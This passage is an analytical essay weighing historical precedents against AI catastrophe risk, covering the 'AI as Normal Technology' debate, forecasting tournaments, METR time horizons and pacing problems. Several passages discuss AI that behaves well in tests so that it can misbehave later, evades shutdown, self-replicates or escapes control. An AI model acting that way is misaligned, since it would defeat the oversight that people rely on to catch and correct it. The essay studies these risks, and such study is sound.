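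Laplace's rule of succession put the risk from the next invention at about 1%. For twelve disasters in twelve cases, the same rule gives 13/14, or about 93%. If you are 90% sure that inventions are the right comparison and give the other 10% to successor species, your estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93%, or about 10%. If you are 99% sure about inventions, the estimate is about 2%.

Nearly all of the 10% comes from the small weight on successor species. Even if you counted a thousand inventions, the estimate would still be more than 9%. So it depends mainly on how you divide the weight between the two groups, which counting past cases doesn't determine.

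Alexander does not believe the 100% figure, and his own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33%. He says people on the forum LessWrong call this game "reference class tennis" and think the only way to win is not to play. He objects that anyone who appeals to a base rate, including Tyler Cowen, must justify choosing that one.

The record of successor species is also much less clear than the record of inventions. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived in the same part of Africa for nearly half a million years, which makes it less likely that *Homo erectus* wiped out *Homo habilis*. Neanderthals interbred with our ancestors, and researchers still argue about why they disappeared. Some early species may have evolved into later ones. More than 99% of all species that have ever lived are extinct, so the extinction of our predecessors is weak evidence that their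 successors killed them.

You could also widen the comparison to every species that has had to live alongside a more intelligent one. Most of these have survived so far. Chimpanzees still exist, although their forests are shrinking and their future depends on human decisions. This is only mildly reassuring, since most people would consider it a catastrophe if humanity ended up in the chimpanzees' position.

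In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to put numbers on comparisons like these. For the comparison with species, his estimates of the risk ranged from less than one in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted average was about 6%, but their geometric mean, which gives very small estimates more influence, was 0.014%, about 400 times lower. So people who agree on a reference class can still disagree greatly about its base rate.

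In a discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader asked Freitas-Groff about human subspecies, arguing that AI will compete with us more closely than mammoths or lions did. Freitas-Groff found the comparison interesting but thought the base rate was very unclear. He guessed that it was similar to the rate for species in general.

### Which similarities support a prediction

AI has something in common with steam engines and even with animals, but most of these similarities are useless for prediction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). If one piece of copper conducts electricity, you have some reason to think that the next piece will too, but learning that one man in a room is a third son gives you no reason to think that the next man is.

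Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how deep the problem goes. Let's say a thing is grue if it is green and first examined before 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. If both facts supported predictions equally well, we should expect emeralds first examined in 2031 to be both green and blue.

Goodman's answer was that we should rely on the categories people have long used in successful predictions, which favors "green" over "grue." Applied simply, though, this rule is biased against new categories. It would favor treating a self-improving machine as an "electrical device," because "machine that improves itself" has almost no history of successful predictions. But the machine could still behave differently from other electrical devices.

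In practice, it helps to look for what causes the outcome. Copper conducts because of how its electrons are arranged, and the next piece has the same arrangement, so we can expect it to conduct too. But being in a room doesn't make a man a third son, so finding one third son there gives us no reason to expect the next man to be one.

Humanity probably survived earlier inventions because they mostly did what people used them for, they broke down in one place at a time, and people could switch them off and repair them. If all of this is true of AI, the record of past inventions is good evidence about it. But the fact that people made AI doesn't guarantee that it shares these traits.

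Where one human species did displace another, both presumably needed the same food and territory, and the newcomers had children and looked after their own interests. Current AI systems depend on people for electricity and chips, and people choose how to train them. The comparison would be much closer for systems that had their own goals and could maintain themselves without us. Both comparisons therefore depend on assumptions about how AI will behave, which you can't check by counting past cases.

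Whether something is unprecedented depends on how specifically you describe it. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in 1940 with a deck that was unusually narrow and shallow for its length, and four months later it twisted apart in a moderate wind. It had plenty of precedents as a suspension bridge, most of them still standing, but few as a very flexible suspension bridge.

The bridge would have been just as unprecedented if it had been the first purple one in the state, but nobody would have had a reason to worry. Its flexible deck mattered because wind destroys bridges by making them move. So when someone calls AI unprecedented, it helps to find out whether its new features affect how it could do harm, or how people have kept earlier machines from doing harm.

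### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI should be compared with electricity and the internet. In their view it is a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since electricity changed nearly everything.

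Narayanan and Kapoor base their case more on how technologies affect society than on a count of harmless inventions. Laboratories can improve AI very quickly, but they think its benefits and risks arise mainly when people use it. Adoption is slow, which gives companies, courts and regulators many chances to intervene. They also think there is no useful reference class for calculating a probability of AI catastrophe, so they would presumably reject both the 1% and the 93%.

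The industries Narayanan and Kapoor cite did a lot of harm. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and airlines all went through periods in which companies competed by neglecting safety. The companies could do this because the harm fell on other people, and the practice stopped once regulators held the companies responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo was the most cautious of the main companies and became the leader in safety, while Cruise and Uber had worse safety practices and dropped out.

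People often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is the better comparison for accidents. Countries raced to build bombs but not carelessly designed reactors, because a reactor accident would mostly hurt their own citizens. This is a good causal argument, but it applies only where the harm stays local. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

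Social media is a less reassuring precedent. Its recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market pressure did not make them safe and that regulators acted slowly. They explain that it is very hard to trace a social problem to an algorithm, whereas people can easily see when a car caused a crash. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media. So even if AI is a normal technology, we don't know which earlier technology a given use of it will resemble.

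Their critics mostly accept this history but argue that AI has features that would keep it from following the same pattern. The fullest reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and colleagues. Derek Thompson admires the original essay and thinks it fits the economic evidence so far, but he worries more about the risks than its authors do.

### Generality

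Narayanan and Kapoor regard generality as an old trend in computing. They picture a ladder on which each rung reduces the work needed to make a computer do something new. Machine learning is one rung, because it let programmers collect examples instead of writing out the logic of every task, and large language models are a further one.

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that the latest AI tools let people bypass their institutions. A hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis had to hold meetings, pay a company millions of dollars and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants advice from a chatbot can just open one. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions.

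Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such figures mix serious uses with mundane ones, such as transcribing dictated notes. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor add that malpractice law and professional codes still apply to doctors who use chatbots.

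The lower figure is probably the better guide to risky use, but it doesn't fully resolve the objection. If hospital committees helped keep medical software safe, people who use a general-purpose chatbot lose that protection. So generality weakens one of the old safeguards, though several others remain.

### Autonomy

Unlike a dynamo, which does nothing until somebody connects it to something, AI agents can take many steps by themselves. People disagree about how much they can do on their own. In May 2026 Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still could not do any 2022 job from start to finish without supervision.

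Later that month, Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, and found a lot wrong with it. The "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and Google had not released it or the code. But they agreed that the experiment adds to growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods with almost no human help on certain kinds of tasks.

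Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control anyway, because AI that makes wild mistakes is bad for business and because organizations test a system on small decisions before they trust it with large ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. Narayanan and Kapoor would also borrow methods from engineering, such as automatic cutoffs and rules that limit a program's access to what its task requires.

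These methods have a good record against accidents and ordinary criminals. The AI Futures Project accepts that they will be useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, but doubts that they would stop a much more capable system that was trying to defeat them. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from most people but not from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies lock their doors too, but they also put a lot of effort into checking that their employees are loyal.

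The comparison with earlier technology is weakest on deception. A dangerous AI system might behave well during a test so that it could misbehave afterward, which no steam engine could do. The test with the paperclip robot works only if a dangerous system fails it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception. They call it a "mere engineering problem" and note that investigators can look inside a model and use other AI systems to catch it. They may be right, but the history of electricity doesn't support them on this point, because nobody had to solve that problem for electricity.

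### A tool or a rival

The dispute about control stems from a disagreement about whose abilities are growing. Advances in AI could make people more powerful, as a better tool does, or relatively weaker, as a more capable rival species would. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is like a tool. They say people are powerful because of their technology, and that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have its help.

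This is partly a matter of definition, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people with AI. It makes a practical difference only if the people contribute something. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted chess games between teams of humans and computers, and for some years a good team could beat a computer playing alone. Today the human can hardly do better than accept the computer's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this about chess, but they think it happened because chess rewards fast calculation, and they expect few important tasks to be like it.

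"AI as Normal Technology" makes the testable predictions that AI will not clearly outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit of what is possible should be at the human level. It argues that people in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the best forecasters, but individual amateurs and then teams of amateurs have since beaten them.

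In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misses their point. They agree that better data and tools improve human forecasting, but they think simple tools already give a trained team almost everything that more computing power could.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, reported that by the spring of 2026 language models forecast better than the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters. Extending the trend in a straight line, the institute estimated that the models would catch up in mid-2027. A clear lead over skilled teams, rather than a tie, would refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

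### Self-improvement

The AI Futures Project says its main disagreement with the essay is about self-improvement. It expects that within two to ten years AI models will begin to build better models, each improving on the last, until they are so capable that today's estimates of their limits are irrelevant. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, put the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60%.

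Narayanan and Kapoor discuss AI self-improvement only briefly. They say AI research already relies heavily on AI, and they expect its role to grow gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but says this doesn't show how fast progress will be, because even very fast change looks gradual when measured in small enough steps.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains the omission by arguing that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. A brilliant AI that invents a drug still has to wait for patients to take it in a trial.

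Critics can reply that some external limits are less fixed than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because it was unsafe to let them learn quickly on real roads. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive on the same roads in a few months. Teenagers need far less practice than the software did, so the delay came partly from AI's inefficient learning, which better AI could fix.

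External limits, such as the time a drug trial takes, would still apply, but mostly to people who want to do something useful and legal. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organization to adopt anything. For such cases they rely on the balance between attack and defense rather than on slow adoption, and a rapidly improving AI could upset that balance.

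Self-improvement, if it happens, is therefore a new feature that bears directly on the cause of harm. METR thought it unlikely that the model it examined in late 2026 could fully automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

### Capabilities nobody foresaw

According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson also argues that AI is abnormal because its risks can emerge without its developers knowing about them. *Prospect*'s "Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird" (2025) makes a similar objection, describing AI as far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

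Narayanan and Kapoor reply, with good reason, that new technologies normally have surprising effects. Nobody worked out the social effects of cars or social media from their design. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their guide that the mental health problems of some chatbot users surprised most observers, while the wave of AI election manipulation that many people predicted had not happened by 2025.

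Kapoor and Narayanan also have a precedent for machines with alarming new abilities. For years, security researchers have had automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used the tools to fix their own systems, which they could access more easily than attackers could. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough. Worms spread in an unprecedented way, and fifteen-year-olds could take down major websites, but society recovered without banning computers.

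These precedents are a better guide to surprising effects than to surprising abilities. The engineers who built dynamos didn't foresee suburbs or night shifts, but they knew what a dynamo could do. Companies that train language models have to test them afterward to find out what they can do, and the tests miss some abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations because its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for so long. A hidden ability may well be harmless, so the possibility of one is not evidence that a given model is dangerous. But hidden abilities make it harder to design safeguards in advance, which the builders of earlier machines could usually do.

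The word "normal" may cause some of the disagreement. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that even the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe would be very strange, since people would have to debate whether their machines were conscious and had rights. It says humans have not dealt with anything comparable since the Neanderthals died out. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that nobody would have understood what they were arguing against.

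### How reasoning from precedent has performed

In early March 2020, Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" looked at how fast cases were multiplying and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world usually doesn't change much, even if they couldn't say what would stop the virus. Cowen was unsure who was right but was becoming more worried.

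The AI Futures Project uses this as a warning against waiting for certainty about AI. It also raises the objection that it has picked one alarm that came true over others that didn't, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The people who relied on base rates arguably chose the wrong reference class. Most new viruses don't cause pandemics, but those that spread easily between people and have already escaped containment cause them much more often.

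Forecasting tournaments are better evidence, because the organizers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests, and 80 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and similar dangers. Superforecasters tend to start from base rates, so their forecasts are a fair test of reasoning from precedent.

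The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The participants spent months discussing their reasons, with prizes as an incentive to persuade each other, but the groups' estimates hardly converged.

Nobody can check those estimates yet, but in 2025 the institute checked the short-term estimates, including four about AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

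| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition math problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more so. The median superforecaster expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but it came in July 2025. Across all resolved questions, though, neither group was clearly more accurate. Both were too optimistic about some climate technologies, for instance. The institute also found no clear relationship between how accurate people were and how much they worried about extinction.

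The superforecasters may be underestimating the danger as well, but that doesn't follow from their forecasts about math scores. The chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is the chance that sufficiently capable AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Those forecasts test only the first number.

Suppose a superforecaster reached her estimate of 0.38% by assuming a 10% chance that capable AI arrives and a 3.8% chance that it causes extinction if it does. If she now accepts that capable AI is certain to arrive, her estimate rises to 3.8%, which is higher than the experts' median. But if she started with a 76% chance of capable AI and a 0.5% chance that it would cause extinction, her estimate rises only to 0.5%.

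Another study by the institute suggests that many sceptics are closer to the second case. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were experts and gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group changed its mind much, even after spending weeks on the project and coming to understand the other's arguments.

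The two groups disagreed surprisingly little about what AI would be like by 2030. They looked for questions that would be settled by then and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

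The groups differed more about the distant future and about which assumptions to start from. Sceptics tended to start from how rare extinction is and how slowly the world usually changes. Worried participants gave more weight to the inherent risk of building something smarter than ourselves. These starting points are close to Alexander's two reference classes, and months of careful discussion between well-informed people did not settle which one to use. The groups were much closer on whether AI would have severe effects, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

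Waiting would not do much to settle who was right about extinction by 2100, either. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing it and the experts gave it 3%, so they put the chance of avoiding it at 99.62% and 97%. If people are still around in 2100, that will favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. If AI has killed everyone, that would favor the experts by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

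## Whether rapid change makes harm more or less likely

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve, but fast progress can bring new protections as well as new hazards. We can separate the effect of pace from the effect of new kinds of technology by asking whether the world would be safer if the same inventions arrived over ten years or over a hundred.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes risks that build up for as long as a situation lasts from risks that come with a particular step. For example, people will be exposed to asteroids until they can deflect them, so developing that ability sooner reduces the total risk. The risk of switching on a powerful new machine for the first time comes mainly from the step itself, so hurrying does not reduce it.

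Faster technological change can make catastrophe more likely if learning from each step takes time. Suppose the first generation of a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the lessons from each generation cut the risk of the next by a tenth. The risks add up to 0.1% × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 1%, regardless of the pace. Now suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year rather than each generation, because investigations and new laws take time. With one generation a year the total is still 1%, but with ten a year it is nearly 10%.

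### How speed can make people safer

New technology often helps people defend themselves. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, Moderna designed a vaccine within days, and regulators authorized it that December. The same work would have taken far longer with the laboratory methods of 1980.

But defenders also have to keep up. Suppose they get each new tool eight months after attackers do. If the tools double in power once a year, the attackers' tools are 1.6 times as powerful as the defenders'. If they double every four months, the attackers' tools are four times as powerful. Defenders who get the tools first benefit in the same way, so faster progress increases the advantage of whichever side is ahead.

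Progress also makes people richer, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that richer societies are safer. In 2010 an earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people, while one in Chile that released about 500 times as much energy killed around 500. The Haitian earthquake struck close to the capital, which explains part of the difference, but Chile could also afford to enforce strict building codes.

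*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell, models how economic growth affects the risk of catastrophe. In the model, people value an extra dollar of consumption less as they get richer, so they give up more consumption for safety. Faster growth may raise the risk in the short run, but it usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. This result may not hold if governments make bad enough decisions, or if acceleration is itself dangerous enough.

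AI's capabilities have so far come before the wealth it could create. American economic growth was still only average in the spring of 2026, so AI had not yet generated much extra money for protection.

Wildavsky's best-known argument is that people mostly discover how to be safe through trial and error. If nobody may try anything without first proving it harmless, people learn little, including about safety. He compared this to jogging. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run than while sitting still, but people who run regularly have fewer heart attacks overall.

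On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and high-speed automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. The crash was brief enough for the market to recover and for regulators to learn from it.

Trial and error works only if people survive their errors. Wildavsky discussed the political philosopher Robert Goodin's objection that the method was wrong for nuclear power because the same physics that makes small accidents possible makes large ones possible. Wildavsky accepted that preventing harm in advance makes sense when people understand a danger well. But if a danger is both poorly understood and impossible to survive, people can neither plan for it properly nor learn from the mistake.

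Frequent small failures are therefore reassuring only if they have the same causes as the large ones and engineers learn from them in time. If an investigation takes a year, its findings are useful for nine years when engineers redesign the product every ten years, but they come two designs late when engineers redesign it every six months. AI companies that release models gradually also rely on trial and error.

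### Why rules and foresight fall behind

Legal scholars call the growing gap between technology and the rules for it the pacing problem. A 1986 American law let the police read email without a warrant once it had sat on a provider's server for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, so lawmakers assumed that anyone who left messages there that long had abandoned them. Twenty years later, people kept their whole correspondence online, but Congress had not changed the rule.

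The European Union had a similar problem with AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, and the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some during the negotiations, and the act entered into force in August 2024.

Some old laws still work when technology changes. Fraud is illegal whether the swindler uses a letter or a chatbot, and courts can apply negligence law to machines that didn't exist when it was developed. The pacing problem, the tendency of law to lag behind technology, is worst for rules that depend on technical details and for agencies that need expert staff. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that the pace of AI development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity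 to govern it.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, that would remain even if lawmakers worked quickly. While a technology is young, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unpaved roads. By the time people understood what cars do to air and cities, they had already built suburbs that were hard to live in without a car.

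Rapid adoption can make the dilemma worse. If a technology's effects take five years to appear and society takes fifteen years to become dependent on it, people have ten years in which they know about the problem and can still fix it fairly cheaply. If society becomes dependent in three years, people learn about the problem two years too late to fix it that cheaply.

AI is in some ways easier to change than a road network, because a company can update its chatbot for every user overnight. That isn't true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers cannot recall these models after releasing them, and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

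### Evidence that goes out of date

AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call the choice this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Governments have regulated some technologies too early and others too late. A British law of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited the vehicle to four miles an hour in the country. Parliament designed the rule for heavy steam engines, but a version of it still held back the first motorists thirty years later. Governments waited too long to restrict leaded gasoline.

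Evidence about AI can become outdated quickly. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every four months, and that a study of a model's safety takes twelve months from the first test to publication. The measure doubles three times in that period, so when the study is published, the newest models score eight times as high as the model it tested.

The four months in this example is close to the measured rate. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models on METR's original plot doubled every four months, and that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

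The answer depends heavily on how quickly AI time horizons double. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in science questions, math contests and software were doubling every two to six months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Horizon in a 12-month-old study, compared with now |
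|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 30% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 25% |
| 4 months | 8 times | 12.5% |
| 2 months | 64 times | 1.6% |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable for the tasks that METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take, and it moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but it would not change the doubling time because it would affect every model equally. The doubling time might be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

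An AI system with one eighth of another's time horizon is not one eighth as capable, let alone one eighth as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

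The measure also leaves out most of what people do at work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can usually score the answers. The human times come from skilled people who were new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task faster. At the start of 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

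Models do worse on work that requires judgment. For its November update, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

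Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

If that ratio stayed constant, a twelve-month-old study would be just as out of date as before. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. If ordinary work improves more slowly than test scores, safety findings about ordinary work will stay current longer than the table suggests. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

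Some findings also stay true for longer than others. If a model can find serious flaws in software, better models probably can too, but a finding that a model cannot do something dangerous may not hold for the next one. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities needed to escape human control. They used evidence from before December 2025, so by the end of 2026 it was a year old. Their conclusion may still be true, but anyone relying on it needs newer tests.

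### Fast capabilities and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI does most of its good and harm through use, and that use spreads slowly. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products, individual people and companies deciding to use those products, and their use spreading through society. They argue that only the first stage can be very fast, so society would have decades to adjust even if laboratories moved much faster than they do now.

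Their main historical example is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that factories gained little in productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Owners who installed electric motors in their existing factories saw only small improvements. The large gains came after they rearranged whole buildings around production lines, gave workers more independence, and changed hiring and training. Each industry had to work out these changes by experiment.

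AI may also spread slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about fifty uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as commit a crime or file an insurance claim. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to catch before they are put to use. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

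Bengio and colleagues reported that by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, and that people had taken up AI faster than the personal computer. More than half the population used it in some countries, but probably less than 10% did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates how quickly people are adopting AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers were also expensive, so people who bought one probably meant to use it, while anyone can try a chatbot for free.

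Hours of use are the better measure of AI's effects on jobs and productivity, but some harms depend more on the number of users. If a chatbot seriously harmed one in 10,000 of its 700 million weekly users, that would be 70,000 people, even if most of them used it for only a few minutes. So AI can harm many people quickly even if it changes the economy slowly.

The diffusion argument is also weaker for deliberate attacks because, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, attackers needn't wait for an organization to adopt AI. A hospital may have to retrain its staff and satisfy a regulator before it can use AI to protect itself, so slow adoption may help the attacker. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now. They add that freely available models are only a few months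 behind the best ones, which leaves defenders little time to prepare.

Attackers also face delays in some fields. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials and equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from a text. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about the slowness of the physical world applies fairly well to that person, but hardly at all to someone who uses one computer to attack another.

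AI companies are another exception, because they can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR study that found Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The study also found that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. The figure is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic had METR redact some of the evidence.

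If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up other AI research, the balance between the two may not change. But AI has improved most at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as raising a test score, and its poor results on designing new tests suggest it helps less with deciding what to test for. Faster research could therefore produce more capable models without a matching improvement in safety testing.

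### How often trends break

All of this assumes that progress follows a trend, so that people know roughly how fast they have to adapt. A sudden jump would be harder to prepare for. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, looks for past examples of such jumps.

The group collected records for nearly forty measures of technology, such as the height of buildings, the size of ships and the power of explosives. For each new record, it calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate the record represented. It counted jumps of more than a hundred years as large.

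AI Impacts found ten events that clearly met this standard, and 53 others that caused smaller or less certain jumps. The first atomic bombs were one of the ten. They released so much more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives that the jump equaled thousands of years of progress. The others included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures, and the George Washington Bridge in New York, which nearly doubled the record span for a suspension bridge.

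Large jumps were rare, averaging about one per thousand years in each trend, so the chance of one in a given trend over the next decade would be about 1%. Across thirty independent trends, the chance of at least one large jump is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts mostly studied trends in which somebody already suspected a jump.

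A jump isn't necessarily dangerous. Of the ten events, only the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile did much to make a catastrophe possible. The record-setting George Washington Bridge is still standing, whereas the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which had a shorter span but a flexible deck, collapsed.

The study is less reassuring about AI than the 1% suggests, because it measured jumps in years of earlier progress. A hundred years of progress could be quite a small improvement in a trend that had barely moved in centuries, but in one that doubles every four months it would be 300 doublings, a factor of about 10^90. So no AI trend could plausibly contain a large jump by this measure. But a model only one year ahead of that trend would have a time horizon eight times as long as expected, and test results from the previous model would be a year out of date on the day the new one came out.

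## Whether earlier AI models are evidence about the next one

People have warned about one AI model after another, and none of those models has caused a catastrophe. This is limited evidence about the next model, because developers build each model to do things the last one couldn't, and the warnings are about those new abilities. Some people conclude that the next warning will be wrong too, which is the argument from the record applied to earlier AI models instead of earlier inventions. The argument seems stronger in this form because a new language model has far more in common with the last one than with a steam engine.

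### The drug-dose analogy

Scott Alexander criticizes the argument in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns him not to go higher, but he survives 250 mg and 500 mg. He now thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

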